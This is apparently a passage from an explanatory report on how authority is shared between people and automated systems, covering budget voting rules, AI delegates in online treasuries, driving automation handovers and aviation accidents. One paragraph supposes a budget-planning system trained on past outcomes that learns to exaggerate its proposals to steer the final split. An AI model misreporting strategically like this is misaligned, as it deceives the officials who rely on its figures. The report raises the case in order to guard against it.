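The Court of Chancery then considered three remedies. It rejected doing nothing because the harm would continue, and it rejected appointing a custodian as a permanent tie-breaker because the founders were relatively young and an outsider might have to supervise them for decades. It chose to separate the founders by ordering the custodian to sell the company. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017 by four votes to one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017). In February 2018, almost four years after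 the founders first sued each other, the Court of Chancery approved Shawe's purchase of Elting's shares (Fox Rothschild, 2018).

### The even split at the Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Rulings need at least four votes (Michigan Public, 2025). This protects each party from enforcement by the other, but it also lets three members block any action. When the commission deadlocks on an enforcement case, no penalty follows, so the outcome favours whoever opposed enforcement. Adav Noti, a former general counsel of the commission, says it achieved little even with all its seats filled. He may be partial, since he now runs a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, but the voting rule explains how such deadlocks arise.

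The Federal Election Commission was deadlocked for more than a decade until one Democrat began voting with the three Republicans to loosen limits on political money, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). The formal rule stayed the same, but one member now determined whether the commission could act. An even split can therefore give unusual power to a member who is willing to vote with the other side.

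The commission is now paralyzed for a different reason: it has lacked a quorum since May 2025. It needs at least four members in office to take such decisions. In the twelve months before it lost its quorum, it closed 180 enforcement cases. It has since closed none by vote, and its backlog grew from 154 to 307 cases in a year, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Nearly a third of the waiting cases are approaching the five-year limit for legal action, Greenwood reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026).

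On 1 December 2026, a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees who would join the two remaining Democrats. This would restore the quorum, but any one of the four members could block a decision because decisions require four votes. The grant office could also be unable to decide if the system went offline or the official fell ill. A rule for tied votes does not cover a missing vote, so the office needs a separate rule for absences. That rule might let the remaining party decide urgent applications and keep the others open.

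### Which remedies work with a machine

A buy-sell clause cannot work between the official and the system, because the system has no shares, no money and no reason to name a fair price. The supplier has money and interests, but paying it to end its contract would not settle whether the office should repair a particular roof.

Delay also puts pressure on the official but not on the scoring system, whereas TransPerfect's founders both stood to lose from their dispute. If the official has to clear every file by Friday and can end a deadlock only by changing their own vote, the deadline gives the system something close to a casting vote. Files still deadlocked at the deadline should therefore go to another decision-maker. Mediation has a similar limit, because a fixed formula cannot trade a concession on one application for a concession on another.

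Separation is much easier with a machine than with a co-owner. The office can restrict the system to certain files, take away its vote or replace it, without a trial or a forced sale. The official and the system therefore have equal votes only as long as the office chooses. If the office removes the system whenever its votes differ too often from the official's, the official has the real authority.

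Fallbacks, casting votes and lotteries work much as they do between two people, since none of them requires anything more from the system. Further evidence can help if the system can process it. An arbiter can also break the tie, but a second model is more likely than a person to repeat the first one's errors, and a human arbiter may trust the official more than the system, as the screening results suggest. The office could give the arbiter the reasons for both verdicts without revealing which came from the system. Warren and colleagues could not hide the source, because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human readers' verdicts on paper.

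Among the remedies that need no extra reviews, separation leaves the fewest errors if both kinds of error matter equally and the grant office can reliably tell unusual applications from ordinary ones. If the office keeps the shared vote, the best of these remedies is to give the official the casting vote. If the office can carry out 120 extra reviews, it should first send an arbiter the files that only the official approves. It should also check a sample of the files on which the arbiter overrules the system, and keep separate counts of the deserving and undeserving families the arbiter turned away.

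## Dividing authority over a budget

Two parties who disagree about a budget can settle on a figure between their proposals, which isn't possible when the decision is a yes or a no, as with a grant application. This avoids a tie, but it also gives each party a reason to misstate what it wants, because its proposal affects the compromise figure.

Suppose a city has 100 million to divide between roads and clinics. The official in charge wants 60 million for roads, and an automated planning system has a target of 20 million for roads. Clinics get the rest, so the amount for roads determines the whole budget.

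### Averaging and exaggeration

Averaging the two figures would give a compromise of 40 million, but either party can shift the average by exaggerating. If the official reports 100 and the system still reports 20, the average is 60, exactly what the official wanted. If the system then reports 0, the average falls to 50. Neither party can then bring the result closer to its target, because the official cannot report more than 100, the system cannot report less than 0, and any other report would move the result further from that party's target.

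Renault and Trannoy proved in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2003) that averaging a single number always leads to one such resting point. Everyone who wants more than the final figure reports the maximum, and everyone who wants less reports the minimum. With two equal votes, the result is the middle value of the two ideals and 50. Here the system wants 20 and the official wants 60, so roads get 50. If the system wanted 80 instead, roads would get 60, because the official would report 20 against the system's 100.

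When the two ideals lie on opposite sides of 50, the result therefore depends on the range of permitted reports and hardly at all on what either party wants. If the city capped reports at 80, the official would report 80 instead of 100, and the result would be 40. The result also depends on the weights. If the official's report counted for 60% and the system's for 40%, reports of 100 and 0 would produce exactly 60.

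Renault and Trannoy point out that some tax systems already work this way. French companies pay a training tax but choose which institution or programme receives it, so each company's vote is weighted by the tax it pays. Similarly, averaging the official's and the system's reports is the same as giving each of them control of 50 million.

Exaggeration does not necessarily cancel out in a large group. *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation*, which also studies average voting, finds that if people's ideals average 50, the result can still be about 20 points higher or lower.

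People exaggerate their budget proposals when they can see how to benefit from it. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had laboratory groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal split and lost more the further the result was from it. When the budget was set by averaging the proposals, participants mostly made extreme proposals if the best proposal was easy to identify, and did so less if it was hard to work out.

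A fixed formula that calculates 20 from traffic and health data will report 20 whatever the official does. The official can then exaggerate unopposed and get 60, so the system's equal vote gives it little influence. A machine would exaggerate too if its developers optimised it for the final split, for example by training it on past budget rounds and rewarding it when road spending ended up near the target. Low reports would earn more reward, so training would favour them even if nobody intended this. The system's reports would also be exaggerated if someone with a stake set the target. For example, a head of clinics who hopes for 20 could enter 0. A reviewer should therefore find out what the developers optimised the system for and who can edit the target.

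### The median with a fixed third figure

One remedy, based on *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980), is for the city to take the median of the two proposals and a third figure that it has fixed in advance. Economists call the third figure a phantom because it is counted like the ballot of a voter who does not exist. If the proposals are 20 million and 60 million and the city uses last year's 45 million as the third figure, roads get 45 million.

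Each side now does best by reporting honestly. If the official reports any figure above 45, the result stays at 45, and any report below 45 lowers it, which the official does not want. If the system reports any figure below 45, the result also stays at 45, and any higher report raises it further from the system's preferred figure.

If both parties want more than 45, the smaller increase prevails, and if both want less, the smaller cut does. The budget moves only when the two agree on the direction. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, connect phantoms to an equivalent description based on which groups of voters can win. In the city's case, each million for roads up to 45 needs the support of only one party, while each million above 45 needs both.

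Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, restate Moulin's theorem for a budget with two uses. It covers rules that treat the voters alike and in which small changes to a report never make the result jump. Honesty is always the best policy under such a rule only if the rule takes a median of the reports and fixed phantoms. With two voters, a further condition leaves only one phantom that matters. The condition is Pareto optimality, which means that no other split would suit one party better without suiting the other worse. The city therefore has just one number to choose:

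| Third figure | Amount for roads | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, the lower proposal | Every million for roads needs both parties |
| 45 | 45, last year's amount | Both parties must want a change |
| 50 | 50, an even split | The rule treats roads and clinics alike |
| 100 | 60, the higher proposal | Every million for roads needs only one party |

The rule in the third row treats both parties and both options alike and always reaches a decision. No deterministic rule for two yes-or-no votes can do this, but it is possible here because a budget has a halfway point. The rule also gives the same 50 million that averaging gave after both sides had exaggerated, without requiring anyone to misreport.

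Whoever chooses the third figure has a good deal of authority. If a finance director replaced 45 with 30, the roads budget would fall by 15 million even though neither party had changed its proposal.

Honest reporting also stops being the best strategy if a party does not always prefer figures closer to its ideal. Suppose the official needs the 60 million for a bridge, and anything less is useless. An honest report produces only 45 million, so the official would do better to report 0, which reduces the roads budget to 20 million and leaves more for clinics.

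Using last year's budget as the third figure creates another problem if the parties look ahead, because this year's result affects next year's. Suppose the system's target is 50 million for one year of urgent repairs and 20 million in every later year, while the official always wants 60 million. An honest report of 50 million raises the road budget to that level and keeps it there. A report of 45 million leaves the budget 5 million short of the system's target in the first year, but 5 million closer to its target in each later year than an honest report would. By the third year, the total gain exceeds the first-year loss. A figure from outside the process, such as a long-run average that the council fixed years ago, would avoid this.

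### Budgets with many lines

With three or more lines, the medians may not add up to the budget. Suppose the city also funds schools. The official proposes 60 million for roads, 30 for clinics and 10 for schools, and the system proposes 20, 50 and 30. If the third figure is 30 on every line, the medians are 30, 30 and 30, which leaves 10 million unspent.

Scaling the medians up to fill the gap brings back the reward for misreporting. Puppe and Rollmann give an example with five voters whose medians are 10, 10 and 60. These add up to 80, so the rule scales them to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One voter wants 20, 20 and 60. By reporting 35, 35 and 30 instead, that voter changes the medians to 10, 10 and 30, which the rule scales to 20, 20 and 60. No participant in the experiment exploited an opportunity of this kind, but software that can try thousands of reports in a second might.

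Even so, people reported honestly more often under the scaled median than under averaging, and the results were better for the group. Many gave dishonest reports that served them as well as honest ones would have, so a rule that makes honesty safe does not guarantee honest reports.

Freeman and colleagues solved the adding-up problem with moving phantoms, which rise together until the medians add up to the budget, so the medians don't need to be scaled. In the version that maximises total satisfaction, two parties need only one moving phantom. When it reaches 30, the budget lines add up to 90. At 35 they add up to 100, so the rule stops there.

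| | Roads | Clinics | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official's proposal | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| The system's proposal | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Average, if both are honest | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average, if the official claims 100 for roads | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Moving phantom, whether or not the official claims 100 for roads | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Freeman and colleagues measure a party's dissatisfaction by adding up how far each budget line is from the amount the party proposed. They prove that under this measure, no party can gain by misreporting. A false report can shift the moving figure in the party's favor, but it also directly harms the party at least as much.

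With this protection, the official gets a result 50 million away from their own proposal and 30 million away from the system's, whereas honest averaging would leave each of them 40 million away. The rule also pulls lines towards equal amounts, even though roads may cost more than schools. Freeman and colleagues note that phantoms could move differently on each line, and their proof of honesty does not rely on equal movement. For example, the city could set the phantoms by scaling last year's amounts up or down together. If those amounts were 45, 35 and 20, all between the two proposals, the result would be last year's budget.

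In larger groups, the rule that maximises total satisfaction may be unfair. If 100 residents want everything spent on roads and 99 want everything spent on clinics, it gives roads the whole budget, whereas a proportional rule would split the money almost evenly. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no rule can be truthful, Pareto-optimal and proportional in this sense. The conflict doesn't arise between the official and the system because there are only two of them. If each wants everything for a different budget line, the moving figure stops at 50 and each line gets half.

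Researchers have since looked for better rules. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), De Berg, Freeman and colleagues found truthful rules that do not use moving phantoms, but showed that the known limits on fairness apply to them too. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) adapts the approach to money allocated in whole units. Cembrano and colleagues introduced UtilProp, which produces at least as much total satisfaction as any other proportional moving-phantom rule, whatever the voters report.

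They also propose a stronger kind of fairness, under which each party's equal share of the money may go only to lines that receive no more than that party wants. The 35–35–30 result fails this test. The official's share is 50 million, but the only line the official does not consider overfunded is roads, which receives just 35 million. The city could guarantee this kind of fairness only by giving up either truthfulness or equal treatment of the lines.

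### The power to propose

In many institutions, one party drafts the budget and the other approves it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses what happens when the drafter can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose the system's target for roads is now 80 million, and it proposes that amount. The official still wants 60 million, and if the official refuses, roads get a fallback of 30 million. Assuming the official minds a million too much as much as a million too little, the official accepts, because the proposal is 20 million above the official's ideal and the fallback is 30 million below it. The official would have accepted anything up to 90 million.

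| Fallback for roads | Most the official would accept | What a system that wants 80 can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 30 | 90 | 80 |
| 45 | 75 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |

A proposer can extract more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one. Yet if a new bridge is worth building, the size that best balances costs and benefits does not depend on the condition of the old one.

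Romer and Rosenthal warned about zero-base budgeting, which aims to cut waste by letting a programme's funding lapse unless the legislature renews it. If legislators cannot accept a budget of zero for something like defence, the agency that drafts the proposal can demand more than it could if last year's amount were the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a possible test in Oregon's school districts, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its finances in 1916. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would now spend more, other things being equal, but the paper does not report a test.

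The theory assumes that the proposer wants the largest budget and knows what voters will accept. A school superintendent may want the largest budget out of sincere belief in education. A planning system would pursue it only if someone had given it that target, but it could come close to meeting the second assumption if it stores years of accepted and rejected drafts. Take-it-or-leave-it offers do have the advantage of always producing a decision.

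The city can limit the system's proposal power in several ways. With a fallback of 30, they work out like this:

| Arrangement | Roads, if the system wants 80 | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|
| Take it or leave it | 80 | Accept the draft or fall back to 30 |
| Right to amend | 60 | Change the figure |
| Spending ceiling of 70 | 70 | Accept the draft or fall back to 30 |
| System decides within a band of 35 to 55 | 55 | Nothing within the band |

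The right to amend gives the official the best result in this example and makes the system an adviser. But it requires the official to know what to change, and an actual budget may have thousands of lines. An official who corrects five of them leaves the system with real authority over the rest.

A ceiling takes less work but protects only against overspending. The band protects against underspending too, so a system that would otherwise give roads only 20 has to give them 35. It also spares the official small decisions, but its width needs to be set carefully. If the system can choose 55 without approval and then ask for more, roads get 55 even if the official refuses, so the official will accept up to 65.

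### When no budget passes

Countries differ in what happens when no budget is approved. In the United States, Congress can send the president a spending bill, which the president must accept or veto, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If neither a full-year budget nor a temporary extension becomes law in time, agencies that depend on annual funding must suspend much of their work in a shutdown. In Spain, the constitution automatically extends the previous year's budget until parliament approves a new one.

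A shutdown resembles the case in the top row of the fallback table, and extending last year's budget resembles the case in the third. The threat of closed offices pushes politicians to agree, but on Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning it also helps whoever makes the final offer. Extending the budget weakens that threat, but it lets anyone content with last year's amounts wait while rising prices erode the value of those amounts and new needs go unfunded.

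When an official and an automated system disagree over a budget, extending the old one is usually safer than letting funding lapse, because closed clinics would put pressure only on the official. The city could adjust the extended amounts for inflation and require the council to decide if the disagreement lasts more than a few months.

### Language models in participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. More than 3,000 cities had used it by 2019, according to Freeman and colleagues. It has become a convenient setting for experiments with language models because the choices are concrete and cities publish the votes.

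*LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models' votes with those of people who, in an earlier online experiment, had chosen among 24 projects for Zurich with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers gave Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo the same background, told them to answer as a university student, sometimes with a more detailed persona, and collected 180 model ballots to match the number of people. No money depended on the result, and the researchers controlled everything the models read. *Generative AI voting* (2024) argues that fair methods of collective choice can withstand language models' biases and inconsistencies. If so, the counting rule would be a safeguard, but it would not let a resident correct a ballot that a model had cast wrongly.

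*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) explores training a proxy for each voter, called a "digital twin". The researchers gathered evidence of volunteers' preferences by having them choose between random pairs of policy proposals. In the paper, the twins could be either assistants or intermediaries, and these roles carry different rights. If an assistant fills in a ballot, the voter can still change it before submitting it. If an intermediary votes directly, the voter needs a way to see the ballot and time to replace it. A twin that predicts most choices correctly could still be wrong about the one project a voter cares about.

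Models can also influence a budget before anyone votes. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 to predict how many votes each project would receive in past elections in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, using three prompts with increasing amounts of context. The paper tested prediction, but a city that used the predictions to choose which projects reached the ballot would give the model something close to a veto, because residents could not vote for the projects it left out. A shortlist of predicted winners could also exclude a project that matters greatly to a few people, such as a wheelchair ramp, so the city would need a person who can restore projects and a way for their sponsors to appeal.

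*Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) describes LLMRule, a framework in which language models help design the rule for turning votes into funded projects, rather than choosing the projects themselves. It uses an evolutionary search, repeatedly varying and selecting candidate rules in search of one that balances residents' overall satisfaction with fairness. Residents still cast the votes, and a city can inspect a rule before adopting it, but whoever sets the balance between satisfaction and fairness influences every later budget.

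### AI delegates in online treasuries

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online community that governs itself through votes and programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Its votes can move real money. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars. Most DAOs weight votes by how many of the community's digital tokens a member holds. Members can often delegate their votes, which raises participation but can concentrate power in a few delegates. The survey cites Bittensor, a network for decentralised AI, as a community that uses token-weighted votes to distribute rewards.

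An AI delegate could read every proposal, which few members have time to do. *DAO-AI* (2025) evaluates AI agents as decision-makers in this kind of governance. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that AI agents could raise low turnout, but also that a few sophisticated agents could come to dominate. It proposes capping AI agents' voting power at a set fraction of the total, and says that no current DAO enforces such a cap.

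A cap on an AI agent's share of all tokens may still let it decide a vote when turnout is low. Suppose the cap is 10% and members have delegated exactly that much to one agent. If holders of only another 5% vote, the agent casts two-thirds of the votes and decides the outcome alone. The DAO could prevent this by capping the agent's share of votes cast, or it could require a minimum turnout, not counting AI delegates.

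Members who can withdraw a delegation have some control over future votes, but this helps little if a program pays out the money as soon as a vote closes. A delay between the vote and the payment would give them time to object, though an objection can only prevent the payment if someone has the right to stop the transfer.

### AI drafts in public finance

There is little published evidence on public bodies that use AI to draft whole allocations. Nowak's planner for humanitarian aid comes close, but it has run only in simulations.

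A city that adopts such a tool should check what happens after an official changes a line. If the official adds 10 million to clinics, the total exceeds the budget limit, and the software may recalculate the other lines to make room. It could take the money from a school repair that the official approved an hour earlier. The official therefore needs to be able to lock approved lines and see every change the recalculation makes before the budget goes to a vote.

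## Sharing control of a vehicle

A city that cannot agree on a budget can keep spending last year's amounts while the argument continues. But a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, and carrying on without steering or braking may be the worst thing it could do. Compromise can be dangerous too. If a lorry has broken down ahead and the driver steers left while the automated system steers right, averaging their steering takes the car straight into the lorry.

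Vehicle rules therefore mostly give control to one party at a time rather than giving both equal votes. They also specify when control passes to the other party and what the vehicle does if neither takes it.

### Who must respond at each SAE level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The levels are more useful as a list of who has to act when something goes wrong than as a ranking of how capable a car is, though they are easy to mistake for such a ranking.

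| Level | What the system does | Who must respond to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver, who still watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | A person who takes over when the system requests it or something obviously fails |
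| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | The system, which must reach a safe state unaided |
| 5 | Drives by itself wherever a person could | The system |

The change from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for decision rights. A Level 3 user does not have to watch the road for problems, as a Level 2 driver does, but has to notice a request to take over. According to the summary of the standard in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the user also decides whether and how to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to respond. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so a driver's duties can change several times on one journey.

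As a Level 2 system improves, the driver has less to do but remains responsible for catching its mistakes, and people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, as Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951. The United Nations, which sets vehicle rules that many countries share, covers these systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a version that permits features the earlier rules had restricted. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that this would allow risky "Level 2++" technology.

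### A handover, second by second

The most detailed rules for a Level 3 handover are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current limit is 130 km/h. The system drives the car, but the driver can override it at any time. If the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The times below come from the regulation as amended to January 2023.

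| Time since the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The system alerts the driver, suspends any film or other distraction on the car's own displays, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| Until the car stops | The system brakes with the hazard lights on, normally no harder than 4 m/s² |

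The fallback is a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car should stop in the safest place it can reach. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its current lane, which is still hazardous on a motorway. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

Suppose the car holds its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 4), which gives these totals:

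| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m | 19 s |

When the system knows in advance where it has to hand over, such as at a motorway exit, it must make its request early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre before the exit. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

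The driver is the fallback for problems that can wait ten seconds, but some dangers leave no time for a handover. A car at 130 km/h reaches a fallen load 150 metres ahead in about four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to deal with imminent collisions itself. Once gentler braking can no longer avoid a crash, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary and swerving if appropriate. It may end the manoeuvre only when the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off.

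If the car or the system fails severely, the system may begin the stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds, because it may not be able to drive safely for that long.

The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, it must request a takeover. It must also detect at least two different signs of alertness, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and it must request a takeover no more than 15 seconds after the warnings begin. A driver who falls asleep just after giving the last of these signs could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the request and another ten before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h the car covers about two kilometres in that time, so the system has to be able to drive safely without the driver's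 help.

### How long drivers need

Ten seconds is enough for most people to put their hands on the wheel. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and quicker if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

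Most of those experiments put drivers under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when they were ready. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when watching the system and 6.1 seconds when reading a newspaper, but the slowest took more than 20 seconds. A time limit set at the median would be too short for half of the drivers.

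Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering became stable. They may need that long to work out where the other cars are and how sharply the road bends.

If the driver does nothing for ten seconds, the fallback protects them by stopping the car. It gives less protection to a driver who grabs the wheel after nine seconds without understanding the situation, because taking control ends the automated driving. The confused driver may then replace a system that was about to stop the car safely. Under a simple limit on response time, this takeover would count as a success.

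Newer rules address the quality of the handover more closely. In a joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded that a person in a self-driving car need not monitor the road. They called for takeover requests that reach several senses and leave the person enough time to become aware of the situation. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal and technical terms, the new UN rules on automated driving require the person taking over to be properly seated, able to drive and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. A system can detect from touch that someone is there, but not whether they have understood the traffic.

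### What went wrong with shared control in aircraft

Aviation has tried several ways of dividing control that road vehicles mostly avoid, and three accidents show how they can fail.

On many Airbus airliners, each pilot has a small sidestick, and the two sticks do not move together. If both pilots use them at once, the computers add the two inputs, up to the limit of one stick. When one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, the inputs cancel out, which neither pilot wants. A pilot can take priority by pressing a button that cuts out the other stick.

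In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot had taken priority, but the first took it back almost at once without announcing it. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, noted in its 2012 report that pilots cannot easily see each other's sidestick inputs, and that flying at night in cloud makes the aircraft's attitude harder to follow.

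Misunderstood instruments, a lack of training for this situation at high altitude and poor crew coordination all contributed to the crash, which the BEA did not blame on the adding of inputs. The case is better evidence for the narrower point that a priority button is of limited use when each party has trouble seeing what the other is doing. On older aircraft with linked control columns, a pilot can feel or see the other column being pulled back. Some newer aircraft have sidesticks with motors that recreate this link.

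In July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two planes, which coordinate by radio to choose opposite directions, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

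Either the air traffic controller's instructions or those of the onboard collision-avoidance systems could have prevented the 2002 Überlingen collision if both crews had followed the same source. If both had obeyed their onboard systems, the planes would have moved apart. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended and passed below the Boeing, which would have stayed level. The danger came from each crew choosing which source to follow. Germany's accident investigators found that the international rules on the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

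The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an instruction from the system, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The system therefore overrides the controller, but only on how to avoid a collision and for less than a minute. This makes sense because the systems on different aircraft update about once a second and coordinate with each other, while the controller may not know what instructions the pilots have received.

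A majority vote among machines can also go wrong. The Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was making a check flight in an A320 near Perpignan, France, before returning it to its owner. Workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them, froze during the climb and held both at almost the same angle. The computers compared the three readings and discarded the one that differed, which was the only correct one. The crew then slowed down at a dangerously low height to test the stall protection. It did not work, and the aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board.

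Three sensors protect well against independent faults. If each one fails on one flight in 1,000, two or more fail together on about three flights in a million. If careless washing also blocks two at once on one flight in 10,000, that adds 100 failures per million flights, over 30 times as many. A carmaker could make the same mistake by letting two cameras of the same type outvote a radar, since low sun may blind both cameras at once. The carmaker could instead treat a disagreement among sensors as a reason to slow down, without first deciding which sensor is wrong.

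### When a driverless taxi asks for advice

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so companies employ staff who help from a distance. These staff may work as remote drivers, who steer and brake the car over a data link, or as remote assistants, who only supply information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. A half-second delay in the connection matters much less for giving advice than for steering.

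Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, uses remote assistance. Its "fleet response" staff answer queries from the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In 2024, Waymo compared this to phoning a friend and said that its driving system stays in control throughout. If a road looks closed, for example, a staff member might indicate which lane is open, and the system decides how and when to use it.

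When a car asks a person for advice but makes the decision itself, it reverses the usual arrangement, in which a machine advises and a person decides. But some of the car's questions give the person more authority than the word "advice" suggests. If the car waits at a junction until someone confirms that it may go, that person has the right to approve the manoeuvre, and a slow reply has the same effect as a refusal.

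On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars responded. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation that they are choosing the safest action. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and slow replies contributed to congestion. Waymo paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over so that it could bring them back in groups. Its account does not give the number of requests or how long the cars waited.

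Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. A company has 500 cars on the road and ten remote assistants, each of whom can answer two requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send five requests a minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, 500 moving cars would send 30 a minute, but the staff can answer only 20. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 167 cars have stopped and the 333 still moving send 20 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits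 about eight minutes.

Twenty assistants could keep up with the requests, and so could the original ten if each car asked half as often. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It said it had introduced the confirmations as an early precaution and would now give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency planning and more training for firefighters and police. Fewer confirmations shorten the queues, but they also shift real authority from the staff to the cars. To judge whether that is safe, we would need to know how often the staff prevented mistakes.

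The request for help can also fail to get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks too, so the event that made the cars need help also threatened their means of getting it. A system with a fallback that depends on a remote person should have a second fallback that needs no connection.

Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but Stanford CIS points out that a hundred cars stopping at once can block a fire engine or one another. Companies could limit this by having cars whose requests get no reply within a set time pull out of traffic and wait there. They could also give priority to requests from cars that are blocking a road.

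### How the law divides the rights

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, told Insurance Journal that the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote staff. California has since adopted rules that distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. *Automated Driving Roles* reports that under the final 2026 rules, a remote assistant guides the car while the system keeps driving, whereas a remote driver may drive it. Regulators dropped a plan to require a permit for each assistant, but manufacturers must still ensure that assistants are qualified and trained, and must keep records.

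The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for self-driving vehicles among organisations and people. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives itself. If the car needs somebody who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge", and the act generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is on. If no such person is needed, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The full system of authorisation and licensing is not yet in operation.

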